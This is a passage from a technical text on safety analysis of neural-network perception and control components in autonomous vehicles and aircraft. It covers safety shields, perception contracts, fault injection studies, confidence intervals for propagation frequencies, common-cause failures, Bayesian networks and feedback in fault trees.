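- Leaves the taxiway: at the left edge, the command is left when the aircraft is heading straight, or straight when it is heading left. The same applies at the right edge with the directions exchanged (four pairs).

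Failure modes based on the signal's data type would not give this result, because the command "left" is harmful in four states and safe in the other five, so "too far left" is not a failure in itself. Each failure mode includes the aircraft's state as a condition, and the tree combines the command and the state with an AND gate. As with the driver who presses the door button early, one input to that gate is an ordinary circumstance, not a fault.

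This approach also works for planning, which has no single correct answer. In most states two or three commands are acceptable, and the table doesn't rank them, so it doesn't show whether the controller does its job. For example, a controller that starts at the left edge heading straight, and always goes straight, stays at the edge forever without a single failure.

### Motion that is not exact

The table is clear-cut because each command has one certain result. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) models the same task with five positions, three headings and a small chance that wind or a faulty actuator changes the effect of a command. For each of the 45 pairs of state and command, a program calculates the probability that the aircraft fails within five steps, assuming the controller does the best it can afterwards. If this probability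 exceeds a limit λ, the command is forbidden in that state. The permitted commands form a shield, a filter that blocks all others.

The forbidden pairs are again output failure modes, but they now depend on λ. A stricter limit forbids more commands and can leave the controller with no permitted command in some states.

Scarbro and colleagues prove that a shielded system fails within n steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided it always knows its true state, starts in a safe one and never gets stuck. With λ = 0.1, the strictest limit they tried, the bound is 96 per cent after 30 steps. The true probability may be far lower, but an analyst would learn little from putting this bound into a fault tree.

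A shield that operates while the aircraft is moving must also handle uncertainty about the true state. In Scarbro and colleagues' method, the perception network outputs a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, and the shield permits a command only if it is safe in every state in the set. This generally reduced failures in their simulations, which used a small wheeled robot instead of an aircraft. The robot seldom got stuck when the probability was set to 95 per cent, but at 99 per cent and above the sets grew so large that it was very likely to get stuck.

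*Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) estimates the probability of each state as a range that reflects the limited test data. In a small worked example, the probability that a certain command is safe lies between 54 and 87 per cent. A shield that requires 60 per cent blocks the command because it uses the lower end of the range. The guarantee holds as long as the network's true error rates lie within the estimated ranges, but the version that provides it did not scale to the largest models in the paper.

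Dividing a taxiway into three or five strips is crude. The three-position model puts an aircraft 2.8 metres from the centre line in the same strip as one 7.9 metres from it, although only the second is about to leave the taxiway. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2025) instead uses continuous positions and speeds, and checks whether a given controller keeps the system out of its failure states under the worst possible estimation errors and disturbances. The result depends on how large those errors can be. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) bounds them separately for different regions of the state space, since a network may be accurate in one region and poor in another.

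### Perception contracts built from data

A perception contract assigns a set of permitted estimates to each true state. It has to meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in every environment considered, the network's actual estimate lies in the permitted set.
- Correctness: whichever permitted estimate the controller receives, the system stays within a chosen set of safe states.

The TaxiNet requirements meet the correctness condition by construction, because the program derived them from the rest of the system. Evidence that the network conforms to them has to come from data.

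*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) examines a case where conformance is good but not perfect. In its simulated cruise control system, two networks estimate the distance to the car ahead and the car's position in its lane. Miao and colleagues recorded about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates during three hours of simulated driving in varied weather. They used these pairs to train another network that takes an estimate and produces a set of true states that could have led to it. The controller then acts as if the riskiest of these states were the true one.

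Miao and colleagues tested 54 combinations of track, weather and steering method. With perfect perception, all 54 were safe. With the real networks, the car crashed or left its lane in all 45 combinations with bad weather. The correction made 33 of these safe and lengthened those journeys by only 2.8 per cent on average. In the other 12, they found that the true state was at some point outside the predicted set, so the condition for their safety proof did not hold. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, so at ten estimates a second it would miss the true state nearly once a second.

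The 12 failures were unevenly spread across the three steering methods. The correction succeeded in all 15 bad-weather cases with the simplest method, but in only 12 and 6 with the other two. The perception networks, tracks and weather were the same for all three, so the danger of a perception error depended heavily on the software that received it, which an analyst could not have learned from the networks' error rates.

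The same two conditions apply to a learned controller if the contract lists permitted commands instead of estimates. For the taxiing aircraft, the table of safe commands is such a contract and meets the correctness condition. Testers can check conformance by putting the aircraft in each state, varying the light, the weather and the markings, and counting how often the controller gives a harmful command.

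### What lies beneath a harmful command

These methods have an important advantage over a list of known weaknesses. The table of harmful commands covers every harmful command in the model, whatever causes it, whereas somebody has to think of a deficiency before it can enter the tree. If a controller steers off the taxiway because of a shadow that nobody thought of, the tree already has an event for the result. Testing can estimate the probability of that event if the shadow appears in the tests about as often as it does at the airport.

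The tree is empty below that event. The ten harmful pairs come from the aircraft's motion, so they are the same for every controller, including two that differ only in which sensors they use, like networks A and B in the radio-controlled car. The analysis contains no propagation rule that would distinguish such controllers, so the analyst has to connect each sensor failure to each harmful command with the worst-case rule to keep the tree conservative.

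The methods also do not explain the errors that occur when every sensor works. TaxiNet's figures of 26 per cent at one edge and 3 per cent at the other show where the network is dangerous, but not why. The cause could be the lighting on that side, a lack of training images from there, or something in the weights, and each would need a different repair.

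## Measuring propagation by injecting faults

Networks A and B in the radio-controlled car have the same list of harmful commands, but an engineer can tell them apart with a simple experiment that requires neither the weights nor a specification. The engineer places an obstacle in front of the car, makes the left sensor report nothing, and checks whether the car brakes. It brakes with network A but not with network B.

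Fault injection means deliberately corrupting an input, weight or signal and recording what follows. It can supply the propagation rules that a hazard analysis leaves open. The experiments cover only the cases tested, whereas the bounds from a network verifier hold for every input in a region.

### How an experiment works

1. The engineers choose a fault model, which specifies what goes wrong, where, when and for how long. One bit of a weight might flip from 0 to 1, or the camera images might arrive half a second late.
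2. They run the system without the fault and record its outputs. Engineers call this the golden run.
3. They repeat the run from the same starting point with the fault.
4. They compare the two runs and assign any difference to an output failure mode.
5. They do this for many inputs, locations and moments, and count the failures.

In *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network*, Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues (2025) injected faults into a detailed circuit simulation of an accelerator, a chip designed to run neural networks. They processed each image once without a fault, then several more times, flipping one random bit at a random moment in each run. Some flips had no effect on the output, others changed the network's numerical scores but not the class it chose, and the rest changed the class. If a downstream component uses only the class, only a changed class is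 a failure. For a controller that outputs a steering angle, every changed number is a deviation, so the analyst has to set a threshold for failure.

The comparison works only if fault-free runs agree. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) warns that a single golden run is an unsound reference for multithreaded programs, because two correct runs can differ. In *ML-based Fault Injection for Autonomous Vehicles*, Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) handled this variation by running each driving scenario 50 times without faults. They counted a module as vulnerable to the extent that faults in its output pushed the car outside the range of those 50 runs.

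A golden run takes the place of a specification, but it is only as accurate as the network. One of the networks that Jonckers and colleagues tested classifies 70.8 per cent of images correctly, so roughly three in ten of its golden runs presumably give the wrong answer. If a flipped bit happened to correct one of those answers, the change would count as a critical error.

### Three origins of a wrong output

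A wrong output can come from a hardware fault inside the network, from an error at one of its inputs, or from neither. The origin determines where the failure belongs in the network's element of the tree:

| Origin of the wrong output | Place in the element | What injection provides |
|---|---|---|
| A hardware fault corrupts a weight or an intermediate result | basic event | the share of such faults that cause an output failure |
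| A wrong value arrives at an input | input failure mode and propagation rule | the output failures that follow, and how often |
| The network is wrong although nothing has failed | deficiency | nothing directly |

Comparing a golden run with an injected run does not reveal mistakes that the network makes without any fault. If the car ignores a pedestrian in both runs, the experiment records no effect. Engineers can still find such mistakes by checking the fault-free runs for hazards. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal-Aware Bit-Flip Injection on DNN-based Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, did this for openpilot, an open-source driver assistance system, and found that the simulated car left its lane in 1 per cent of fault-free runs. The figure was also 1 per cent with randomly chosen bit flips, so without the fault-free runs an analyst might have blamed the flips for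 the lane departures.

Studies sometimes classify injected faults differently. *AVFI* (Jha, Banerjee and colleagues, 2019) injects data faults, hardware faults, timing faults and "machine learning faults" into a network that learned to drive by imitation. It produces the machine learning faults by adding noise to the weights. This creates a different network, so the new network's mistakes are poor evidence of when the original one goes wrong. *FaultGene* (2026) separates sensor faults from computing faults. It delays sensor data or shifts the assumed position of a sensor on the car, and it uses separate tools to flip bits in the processors.

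### Bit flips inside the network

The accelerator study gives probabilities that an analyst could almost put straight into a tree. The most sensitive part of the chip was the accumulator, a 32-bit register that adds up intermediate results. A flipped bit there changed the chosen class with a probability that depended on the network:

| Network | Task | Accuracy without faults | Highest probability of a changed class |
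|---|---|---|---|
| three fully connected layers | handwritten digits | 96.9% | about 25% |
| LeNet | handwritten digits | 98.6% | about 2.5% |
| LeNet, adapted for colour | small colour photographs | 70.8% | about 30% |

Jonckers and colleagues attribute the low figure in the middle row to redundancy in LeNet, and the high figure below it to that network's lower accuracy, since a small error more easily changes an uncertain decision. Whatever the reason, the propagation figure depends on the network as well as the chip, so the team would have to repeat the measurement after retraining.

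To get the rate of a basic event, the analyst multiplies the measured probability by the rate of the fault. The injection experiment provides only the probability. If radiation flips a bit in the accumulator 100 times per billion hours, the three-layer network gives up to 25 wrong classes per billion hours from this cause, and LeNet gives up to 2.5 on the same digits. *CREATE* (2026), a study of robots with separate planning and control networks, handles the two factors in separate steps. It first applies the same error rate everywhere to measure the networks' resilience independently of any particular hardware, and later uses error rates based on the chip's voltage.

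A controller that makes many decisions in a row can recover from one wrong output. In *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train controllers for two tasks, crossing a grid with obstacles and flying a simulated drone by camera. In the grid, an error that affected a single decision did almost no harm, because later decisions could make up for it. An error that stayed in memory affected every decision and did much more damage.

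In the drone, too, the effect of a fault depended on where it occurred. Flipped bits in the camera image had little effect because the next frame replaced them, but a flipped bit in a weight affected every calculation that used it. Faults in the early layers were also less harmful, because ReLU and a step that keeps only the largest of several values discarded many errors. The last layer, which selects the drone's action, was the most vulnerable.

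"Weight corrupted until restart" and "one result corrupted" should therefore be separate basic events. The direction of the error also matters. In the grid network, a bit stuck at 1 did far more harm than a bit stuck at 0, partly because the stored weights contained about seven times as many 0s as 1s, so a bit stuck at 0 usually already had the right value.

Wan and colleagues also tested a safeguard that skips any value far outside the range seen after training. It doubled the success rate in the grid and lengthened the drone's safe flights by 39 per cent. In a component fault and deficiency tree, the matching mitigation event would be "range check misses the corrupted value".

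### Errors arriving at a controller

Engineers can measure propagation from the inputs by corrupting the data that perception sends to the controller. Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues did this in *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), using a simulation where a car has to cross a one-way street between five vehicles that have right of way. They deleted vehicles from the list that the controller received, added vehicles that did not exist, moved them, hid part of the view, or delayed the whole list. These are input failure modes of the controller, regardless of which sensor or network would have caused them. The controller in the study is conventional software, but engineers could test a learned one in the same way.

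The researchers made 8,695 runs without injection and 9,661 with it. Injection multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.09 overall, by 5.20 for deleted vehicles and by 1.81 for delays. The effect also depended on which vehicle they deleted or invented. Errors involving the first vehicle raised the odds to 6.09 times the baseline, while errors involving the third lowered them to 0.24 times the baseline. A fault tree with a single failure mode, "vehicle missed", would merge these cases.

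The experiment's design makes its results hard to use as propagation frequencies. In half of the injected runs, a random draw at the start decided whether the error occurred, with a probability between 1 and 50 per cent. The average probability was 18.2 per cent, so more than four-fifths of these runs contained no error. A propagation rule needs the frequency of output failures given that the input has failed, but the odds ratios include these error-free runs and so understate the effect of an actual error.

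The distances between vehicles raise another doubt. In this half of the runs, the smallest distance to another vehicle averaged 1.73 metres less than the baseline of 8.62 metres. If the runs without an error resembled the baseline, each error would have had to shorten the distance by about 1.73/0.182 = 9.5 metres, which is more than the baseline distance itself, so something else must have differed between the baseline and the injected runs. A better control would leave the injection program on and set the probability of an error to zero. The collision results look more plausible, since the odds of a collision stayed near the baseline at low error probabilities and rose to 8.53 times the baseline at 50 per cent.

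### From counts to edges

Suppose that engineers replace the braking controller of the radio-controlled car with a third network, C. They test it with an obstacle ahead, at speeds taken from a log of ordinary driving, and the car brakes in every fault-free run. They then inject each input failure 1,000 times:

| Injected failure | Runs in which the car does not brake | Frequency | 95% confidence limits |
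|---|---|---|---|
| left sensor misses the obstacle | 120 | 12% | 10% to 14% |
| right sensor misses the obstacle | 0 | 0% | below 0.3% |
| right sensor sends −1 | 3 | 0.3% | 0.06% to 0.9% |
| both sensors miss the obstacle | 1,000 | 100% | above 99.7% |

For n runs and a measured frequency p, the usual approximation for the confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For the left sensor, this gives 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88/1,000) = 0.12 ± 0.02. The margin depends on p as well as n, so the 1 per cent margin that Wan and colleagues state for 1,000 repetitions holds only for success rates below about 3 or above about 97 per cent. At 50 per cent, the margin is about 3 percentage points.

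The approximation is inaccurate for small counts. With three failures, the lower limit would be negative, so the table uses an exact calculation for that row. With no failures, the formula gives an interval of zero width, which wrongly implies that the failure cannot happen. The rule of three gives a sensible upper limit instead. If the true frequency is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 1,000 runs, the limit is 0.003.

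The simplest way to build the tree is to draw an edge, meaning a connection from an input failure mode to an output failure mode, wherever the count is above zero:

does not brake = left sensor misses OR right sensor sends −1

The fault tree omits the case where both sensors miss the obstacle, because a miss by the left sensor alone is enough to cause the failure. It also omits the frequencies. A Boolean gate can express only that the output fails whenever the input does, so the edge based on three failures looks the same as one based on 1,000.

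At the sensor failure rate used earlier, the tree gives 50,000 failures to brake per billion hours from a blind left sensor. If each sensor failure lasted for one obstacle, the measured frequency of 0.12 would reduce this to 6,000. The analyst can include this frequency in the analysis by adding an event with that probability and joining it to the sensor failure with an AND gate, or by using a probabilistic graph that stores frequencies on its edges.

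The plain Boolean edge is a better approximation for lasting faults. If the left sensor stays blind for the next 20 obstacles, the probability that the car fails to brake for at least one of them is 1 − 0.88²⁰, or 92 per cent, provided that the speeds vary independently as in the tests.

Leaving out the right sensor's edge is risky because the tests do not rule out a propagation frequency of 0.3 per cent. Propagation at that frequency would add 150 failures per billion hours, even if each sensor failure lasted for only one obstacle. By comparison, the complete emergency brake with the original controller fails about 21 times per billion hours. To show that the missing edge contributes less than one failure per billion hours, the engineers would need about 150,000 runs without a failure.

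### The sampling problem

Suppose the engineers look up the speeds for network C and find that all 120 failures happened below 1 m/s, and that the other 880 runs were faster. At low speed the network relies entirely on the left sensor, while at higher speeds a report from either sensor is enough. The 12 per cent is then just the share of slow runs in the log. A test in a car park might have given 50 per cent, and a test on a fast track zero.

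The better rule is

does not brake = (left sensor misses AND speed below 1 m/s) OR both sensors miss OR right sensor sends −1

The engineers could find this rule because they had recorded the speed. If the network's behaviour had depended on the colour of the floor, the failures might have looked random.

*An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs* (2020) describes a framework that estimates the probability of a fault causing a failure as the product of three probabilities: that the program executes the faulty part, that this corrupts the data, and that the corrupted data changes the output. All three hold only for a specified distribution of inputs, which for a car includes the traffic.

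Jha and colleagues used their tool DriveFI to inject faults into driving systems from NVIDIA and Baidu. About 5,000 random injections over several weeks caused no hazard. A corrupted command typically lasted only a moment before the system calculated a new one from fresh sensor data. In one run, the throttle command was wrong for 30 consecutive frames, and the car compensated by braking.

They then searched for dangerous faults with a program that used a probabilistic model of the driving system to predict, for each moment, whether a given fault would make the car's stopping distance longer than the free road ahead. The program selected 561 faults in less than four hours, and 460 of them caused a hazard when the researchers simulated them. These 460 occurred in only 68 of 7,200 scenes. In a typical case on a motorway, another vehicle cuts in and reduces the safety margin from 20 metres to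 2, just as the injected fault raises the throttle command from 0.2 to 0.6.

The two results are not directly comparable because many of the random injections flipped single bits in a graphics processor, which often had no effect on the car, while the search set the outputs of whole software modules to wrong values. The search results also varied with the scenario, so an average over the three scenarios would mostly reflect which ones were chosen. The program found no critical fault in the scenario where all the other vehicles kept to another lane, and it selected 0.20 and 0.36 per cent of the possible faults in the other two.

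Testing every possible injection was impractical. With 41 types of fault and 2,400 scenes, each scenario has 98,400 possible injections, which would take 615 days at nine minutes each. The search avoids running them all, but it does not measure how many dangerous faults the model missed.

Zhao and colleagues found the same contrast for faults inside a network. They flipped two bits at a time in openpilot's driving network, which has more than 53 billion possible pairs. Flipping random pairs caused no accidents in 400 simulated drives. When they searched for the pairs that most distorted the planned path and flipped those at dangerous moments, 24.5 per cent of drives ended in a forward collision and 61 per cent in a side collision.

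By the rule of three, the 400 harmless drives show only that fewer than about 0.75 per cent of random flips cause an accident under the tested conditions. This would still allow about 400 million dangerous pairs. Radiation strikes bits more or less at random, so the random frequency is the right one for a basic event caused by radiation. The searched frequency is relevant to an attacker who can choose the bits, but it is not the probability of any accidental fault. A single genuine case found by the search is also enough to show that the edge belongs in the tree.

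An analyst who needs to know how often faults propagate should measure the frequency separately in each situation, then weight the results by how often the system meets that situation in service. Searching for dangerous cases is better for finding the boundaries where behavior becomes dangerous. Combining runs from both methods in one count gives neither a frequency in service nor a worst case.

### Which module went wrong

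Many systems run several networks in sequence, and a wrong final output does not show which one failed. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) address this problem in a vision system for a railway maintenance vehicle. A detector finds objects near the track and passes some of them, such as speed signs, to specialised classifiers. The researchers added simulated fog, snow, blur and other disturbances to the images, then compared each module's output with its output for the clean image.

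They had no specification of the correct output for each module, so they used metamorphic relations, which are rules about how two outputs should be related when one input is a harmless variation of the other. A classifier must give the same label to the original image and the disturbed one. The detector must not report new objects in the disturbed image, and every object it still reports must keep its label and roughly its position.

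These rules allow the detector to lose objects, because the remaining ones are still a subset of the originals. A detector that finds nothing in fog therefore breaks none of the rules, even though a missed signal is probably the failure that would worry a railway engineer most. A rule against lost objects would be easy to add, but the example shows that metamorphic relations, like any other reference, determine which failures a test can find.

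SETA treats the system as failed if any module breaks its rules. It then calculates how often each module deviated in the failed runs and divides each figure by the total to get that module's share of the blame. A module also gets a point if it runs for only one of the two images. So if the detector misses a speed sign in a failed run, the speed-sign classifier gets a point even though it never received an image. In a fault tree, this would be an omission that starts in the detector and passes through the classifier.

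Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not causation. Their formula also implies that the scores should add up to 1, but the published scores total 0.85 for fog and 0.25 for one type of image noise.

The recorded outputs could still help an analyst who ran two further experiments. Giving the classifier correctly cropped signs from foggy images would measure how often it goes wrong without an error from the detector. Giving it badly cropped signs from clear images would measure how often it passes on the detector's error. The first result belongs in a deficiency and the second in a propagation rule.

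### Testing a hand-written tree

Engineers can also start with a tree and generate the injections from it. The method of Reiter and colleagues, whose speed-limit assistant revealed a missing path from corrupted pixels to late information, works this way. The analyst chooses one component, several or the whole system. A program then calculates the minimal cut sets for each output failure mode of the chosen part and uses them to select faults from a library of prewritten behaviours. It also places monitors at the outputs to report values that are wrong, early, late, missing or erratic.

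Each fault on its own should cause the output failure under an OR gate, while under an AND gate the failure should appear only when all the faults are present. To look for missing edges, the engineers also inject faults that should have no effect on a given output and check whether that output fails.

One run can refute part of a tree. If an analyst has written "both sensors miss it" for network B, a single run in which B fails with only the left sensor blind shows that the AND gate is wrong. The engineers still have to check that the injected fault could really occur and that the simulator did not cause the failure.

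A run without a failure is weaker evidence than a run with one. Reiter and colleagues also kept their original edge from corrupted pixels to wrong advice, even though the simulation produced late advice, because a misreading was still possible and might take a very large number of runs to reproduce. This was cautious, but if engineers add an edge after every unexpected failure and never remove one, the tree gradually approaches the worst-case rule.

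The number of tests grows quickly when engineers test combinations of failures. The train-door element has three inputs with six failure modes each, which makes 18 single failures. There are another 108 combinations of failures at two inputs and 216 at all three, for a total of 342 tests. At 1,000 runs each, the engineers would need 342,000 runs and would have to repeat them for situations such as a moving train or a single pressed button. Placing monitors at all the outputs saves some work, since one run can then test several edges.

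*FastFlip* (2024) reduces the effort of fault injection for ordinary programs by injecting errors into separate sections and combining the results with an analysis of how errors travel between them. It assumes exactly one error per run, which is reasonable for rare bit flips. Its results therefore provide no evidence about an AND gate between two independent faults, because checking that gate requires injecting both.

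## Shared causes, time and feedback

Even if an analyst has a correct fault tree for every component, including the learned ones, connecting their ports can produce a tree that gives the wrong probability, because its formulas treat separate basic events as independent and do not account for time. Engineers can inject two faults together to find out whether the pair causes a failure, but this does not measure how often the faults occur together.

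### Failures that coincide

Suppose a car has two obstacle detectors and brakes if either finds an obstacle. Each misses 1 per cent of obstacles. If the misses are independent, the AND gate gives 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. In the beta-factor model, a standard correction in reliability engineering, a share β of each detector's misses comes from a cause that defeats both:

P(both miss) ≈ 0.01β + (0.01 × (1 − β))²

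| Share of common failures | Probability that both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1% | 0.0002 | 2 times |
| 10% | 0.0011 | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.0050 | 50 times |

A share of 1 per cent is enough to double the result, and tests would hardly reveal it. In 10,000 encounters with obstacles, the engineers should expect one double miss if the detectors are independent and two with the 1 per cent share. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety method behind a BMW system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. They mention the beta-factor model but warn that such parameters are hard to estimate from rare failures.

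Fog is a common cause of errors in camera and lidar detectors. *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates a car with one detector for each type of data. Using rates based on published tests, it injects errors into both detectors 60 per cent of the time in fog and injects no errors in clear weather. If it is foggy 5 per cent of the time and clear otherwise, each detector has an average error rate of 3 per cent, and multiplying the averages gives a double-error rate of 0.0009. The actual rate is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.018, 20 times higher.

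The analyst can correct this by calculating the tree separately for each kind of weather and then weighting the results. Pan and colleagues similarly assume that parallel detectors are independent once the weather is known.

This works only for causes that somebody has listed. A gap in the training data is harder to list because nothing on the road reveals it. If the camera and lidar networks learned from the same recordings, and those contained no overturned lorries, both networks may miss an overturned lorry even though the sensors use different physical principles. In an example from Werling and colleagues, the radar, lidar and camera networks learn from separately collected data for this reason. Separate collection helps with mistakes peculiar to one dataset, but overturned lorries are rare everywhere, so all the datasets may lack them.

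A shared cause can also make a failure more likely and weaken the measure meant to contain it. Werling and colleagues describe a car that is meant to stop safely if its steering control fails. On a slippery road, the steering is more likely to fail and the car takes longer to stop. An AND gate between "steering fails" and "safe stop fails" would greatly underestimate the risk if the analyst estimated both probabilities from all roads together.

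Assuming that failures are independent can also make a system look worse than it is. Suppose low sun blinds only the camera, fog blinds only the lidar, and the two conditions never occur together. These causes cannot make both sensors fail at once, but multiplying the sensors' failure rates gives a nonzero probability that they will.

### Correlation and intervention

Bayesian networks can include shared causes directly, because the same cause can appear in the probability tables of several events. In a causal Bayesian network, every arrow runs from a cause to its effect, so engineers can calculate what would happen if they changed a variable, as well as what to expect when they only observe it.

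Gansch and colleagues illustrate the difference with a camera-based detector. The weather, which is sunny 60 per cent of the time, rainy 30 per cent and snowy 10 per cent, affects both how bright objects are and how often the detector misses them. The second column below gives the miss rate among objects that happen to have a certain brightness. The third gives the miss rate if every object had that brightness and the mix of weather stayed the same. Both follow from Gansch and colleagues' published probability tables.

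| Brightness | Miss rate when observed | Miss rate when set |
|---|---|---|
| low | 8.2% | 5.8% |
| medium | 5.3% | 5.1% |
| high | 4.8% | 5.9% |

High brightness looks best in the second column because more than 80 per cent of the bright objects appear in sunshine, when the detector does well anyway. Setting the brightness to high leaves the weather unchanged:

0.6 × 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.08 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 0.0585

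An engineer who relied on the correlation would brighten the images before they reach the detector. In the model, this raises the overall miss rate from 5.5 to 5.66 per cent. Shifting the images towards medium brightness, based on the causal analysis, lowers it to 5.39 per cent. These changes are small, and the data are invented.

In a fault tree with independent basic events, observing a basic event changes the probability of the top event as much as causing it does, because the probabilities of the other basic events stay the same. The two effects can differ when the analyst takes probabilities from driving data in which the causes are correlated.

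Gansch and colleagues also model a pair of sensors whose results are combined in a fusion step. The first sensor has difficulty with small or hidden objects, and the second with distant objects and dense traffic. Dense traffic also hides more objects, so it affects both sensors. According to the published tables, the sensors miss 1.50 and 1.22 per cent of objects. Both would miss the same object 0.0183 per cent of the time if they were independent, compared with 0.0193 per cent with the shared cause. The difference is only about 6 per cent because traffic has little effect on the first sensor, whose miss rate rises from 1.4 per cent in light traffic to 1.6 per cent in dense traffic. A shared cause makes joint failures much more frequent only if it affects both components strongly, as fog does in the earlier example.

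The Bayesian network can also rank combinations of conditions. The miss rate after fusion is about four times as high for a largely hidden object as for an unobstructed one, nearly ten times as high in dense traffic as in light traffic, and 32 times as high when both conditions are present. A fault tree could list hidden objects and dense traffic as a cut set, but would not grade their effects this way.

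A Bayesian network is a larger model than a fault tree. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs a table with 1,024 rows in the network, but only one gate in the tree. An analyst can build on an existing fault tree, since a gate is a table whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. A Bayesian network can also keep the advantages of separate components. Werling and colleagues recommend object-oriented Bayesian networks, which divide a large network into parts that engineers can reuse in other scenarios.

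### Faults that get through only sometimes

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) gives every edge between two components a probability of passing on a fault. A fault tree is the special case in which all these probabilities equal 1.

One design pairs a learned driving system with a simpler obstacle detector that uses lidar. Engineers can prove which obstacles the detector will find, and it makes the car brake if the learned system has missed one. A new feature lets the detector use lane markings found by the learned system, so that it doesn't stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane.

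Suppose the learned lane detector and the learned obstacle detector are both faulty. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane fault reaches the planner, f₂ the probability that the obstacle fault reaches the planner, and f₃ the probability that the lane fault misleads the backup. The table compares three designs, using illustrative values of f₁ = 0.5, f₂ = 0.8 and f₃ = 0.5.

| Design | Probability that the planner fails | Example | Fault tree (all edges 1) |
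|---|---|---|---|
| learned system alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.9 | 1 |
| with a separate backup | f₁ | 0.5 | 1 |
| with a backup that uses learned lanes | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.7 | 1 |

The fault tree gives the same result for all three designs, so it cannot show the benefit of the backup or the harm from sharing the lanes.

If only the learned obstacle detector is faulty, the backup still prevents the failure, whether or not it uses the learned lanes. Bansal and colleagues prove that this holds as long as the backup uses only functions that are independent of the detector. They don't allow the backup to use anything that feeds the detector, because a single fault there could make both fail.

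"Independent" here means that neither function feeds the other, which is weaker than statistical independence. In the simulated car, one network, TransFuser++, outputs both the lanes and the obstacles, using the same camera and lidar data. Fog could easily corrupt both outputs, and the proof gives no guarantee in that case. Bansal and colleagues also assume that no sensor fails, although the backup and the learned system both depend on lidar. An analyst would have to add these shared causes to the model.

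Edges may not transmit faults independently. If a fault has to pass two edges that each transmit it half the time, multiplying the edge probabilities gives 0.25. But if both edges transmit faults only when the car is moving slowly, and it moves slowly half the time, the correct probability is 0.5.

### When the output changes the next input

A steering controller's command moves the car, and the new position changes the next camera image. If an analyst draws this loop in a fault tree, the formulas become circular:

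- wrong command = wrong reading OR wrong position
- wrong position = wrong command

Substituting the second formula into the first gives "wrong command = wrong reading OR wrong command". If the reading is correct, this holds whether the command is right or wrong, so it can't determine which. Steiner's *Integrating Security Concerns into Safety Analysis of Embedded Systems* (2016) repeats the usual rule that component fault trees must not contain directed cycles. Bansal and colleagues also exclude cycles from their graphs and leave links that would create them for future work.

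The analyst can remove the loop by unrolling it, which means drawing a separate copy of the controller for each time step. Let Sₙ be a wrong reading at step n and Cₙ a wrong command. If the car starts in the right position, then

- C₁ = S₁
- C₂ = S₂ OR C₁ = S₂ OR S₁
- Cₙ = S₁ OR S₂ OR … OR Sₙ

Covering fifteen seconds at ten decisions a second requires 150 copies, and the analyst has to decide which events the copies share. If each reading is wrong (events S₁ to S₁₅₀) with probability 0.0001, independently of the others, the probability of at least one wrong reading is 1 − 0.9999¹⁵⁰, or about 1.5 per cent. If the only possible fault is present from the start and lasts throughout, S₁ to S₁₅₀ are the same event and the probability stays at 0.0001.

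These formulas also imply that a car never recovers from a wrong command. In the fault injection experiments, fresh sensor data often put things right. To include recovery, the analyst can add an event Rₙ, "the earlier deviation remains uncorrected":

Cₙ = Sₙ OR (Cₙ₋₁ AND Rₙ)

If a deviation remains uncorrected at each step with probability 0.8, it lasts 20 more steps with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent.

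Feedback can also make a learned controller less reliable. Suppose developers train a lane-keeping network on recordings of good drivers, who rarely stray to the edge of the lane. From the centre, the network steers wrongly in one decision in 1,000. A wrong decision takes the car towards the edge, where the images are unfamiliar and the network is wrong one time in five. If the car is in the centre, the probability that the next three decisions are all wrong is therefore 0.001 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.00004. An AND gate that treated them as independent events, each with probability 0.001, would give one in a billion, which is too low by a factor of 40,000.

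An unrolled Bayesian network can represent this, because the table for each step can refer to the car's position after the previous step. In an unrolled fault tree, the analyst would need separate events for the centre and the edge, and more events for each further distinction.

### The order and timing of failures

Dynamic fault trees add gates whose output depends on the order of failures. A priority-AND gate fails only if its inputs fail in a given order. Suppose a monitor stops the car when the steering network gives a wrong command. The wrong command gets through only if the monitor failed first, because a monitor that fails later has already stopped the car. When both have the same small, constant failure rate, the monitor fails first in about half of double failures, so an ordinary AND gate gives about twice the correct probability. Other gates describe spare parts that start to wear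 only when they come into use.

Programs often calculate the result by converting the tree into a Markov model, which lists the states of the system and the rates at which it moves between them. Twenty components, each either working or failed, have more than a million combinations of states. Steiner thinks ordinary trees are better for an overview of a system, but that the extra effort of a Markov model may be worthwhile for selected parts.

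Dynamic fault trees don't solve the problem of the lane-keeping network. Their gates record which components have failed and in what order, but not where the car is.

Pan and colleagues model the timing of errors more directly. Their system has successive stages, such as detecting objects and then locating them on the road. A component makes errors of its own at a constant rate λ₀, and each error in the stage before it temporarily raises that rate. In their numerical test, the rate at time t is

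λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ αβe^(−β(t − tⱼ))

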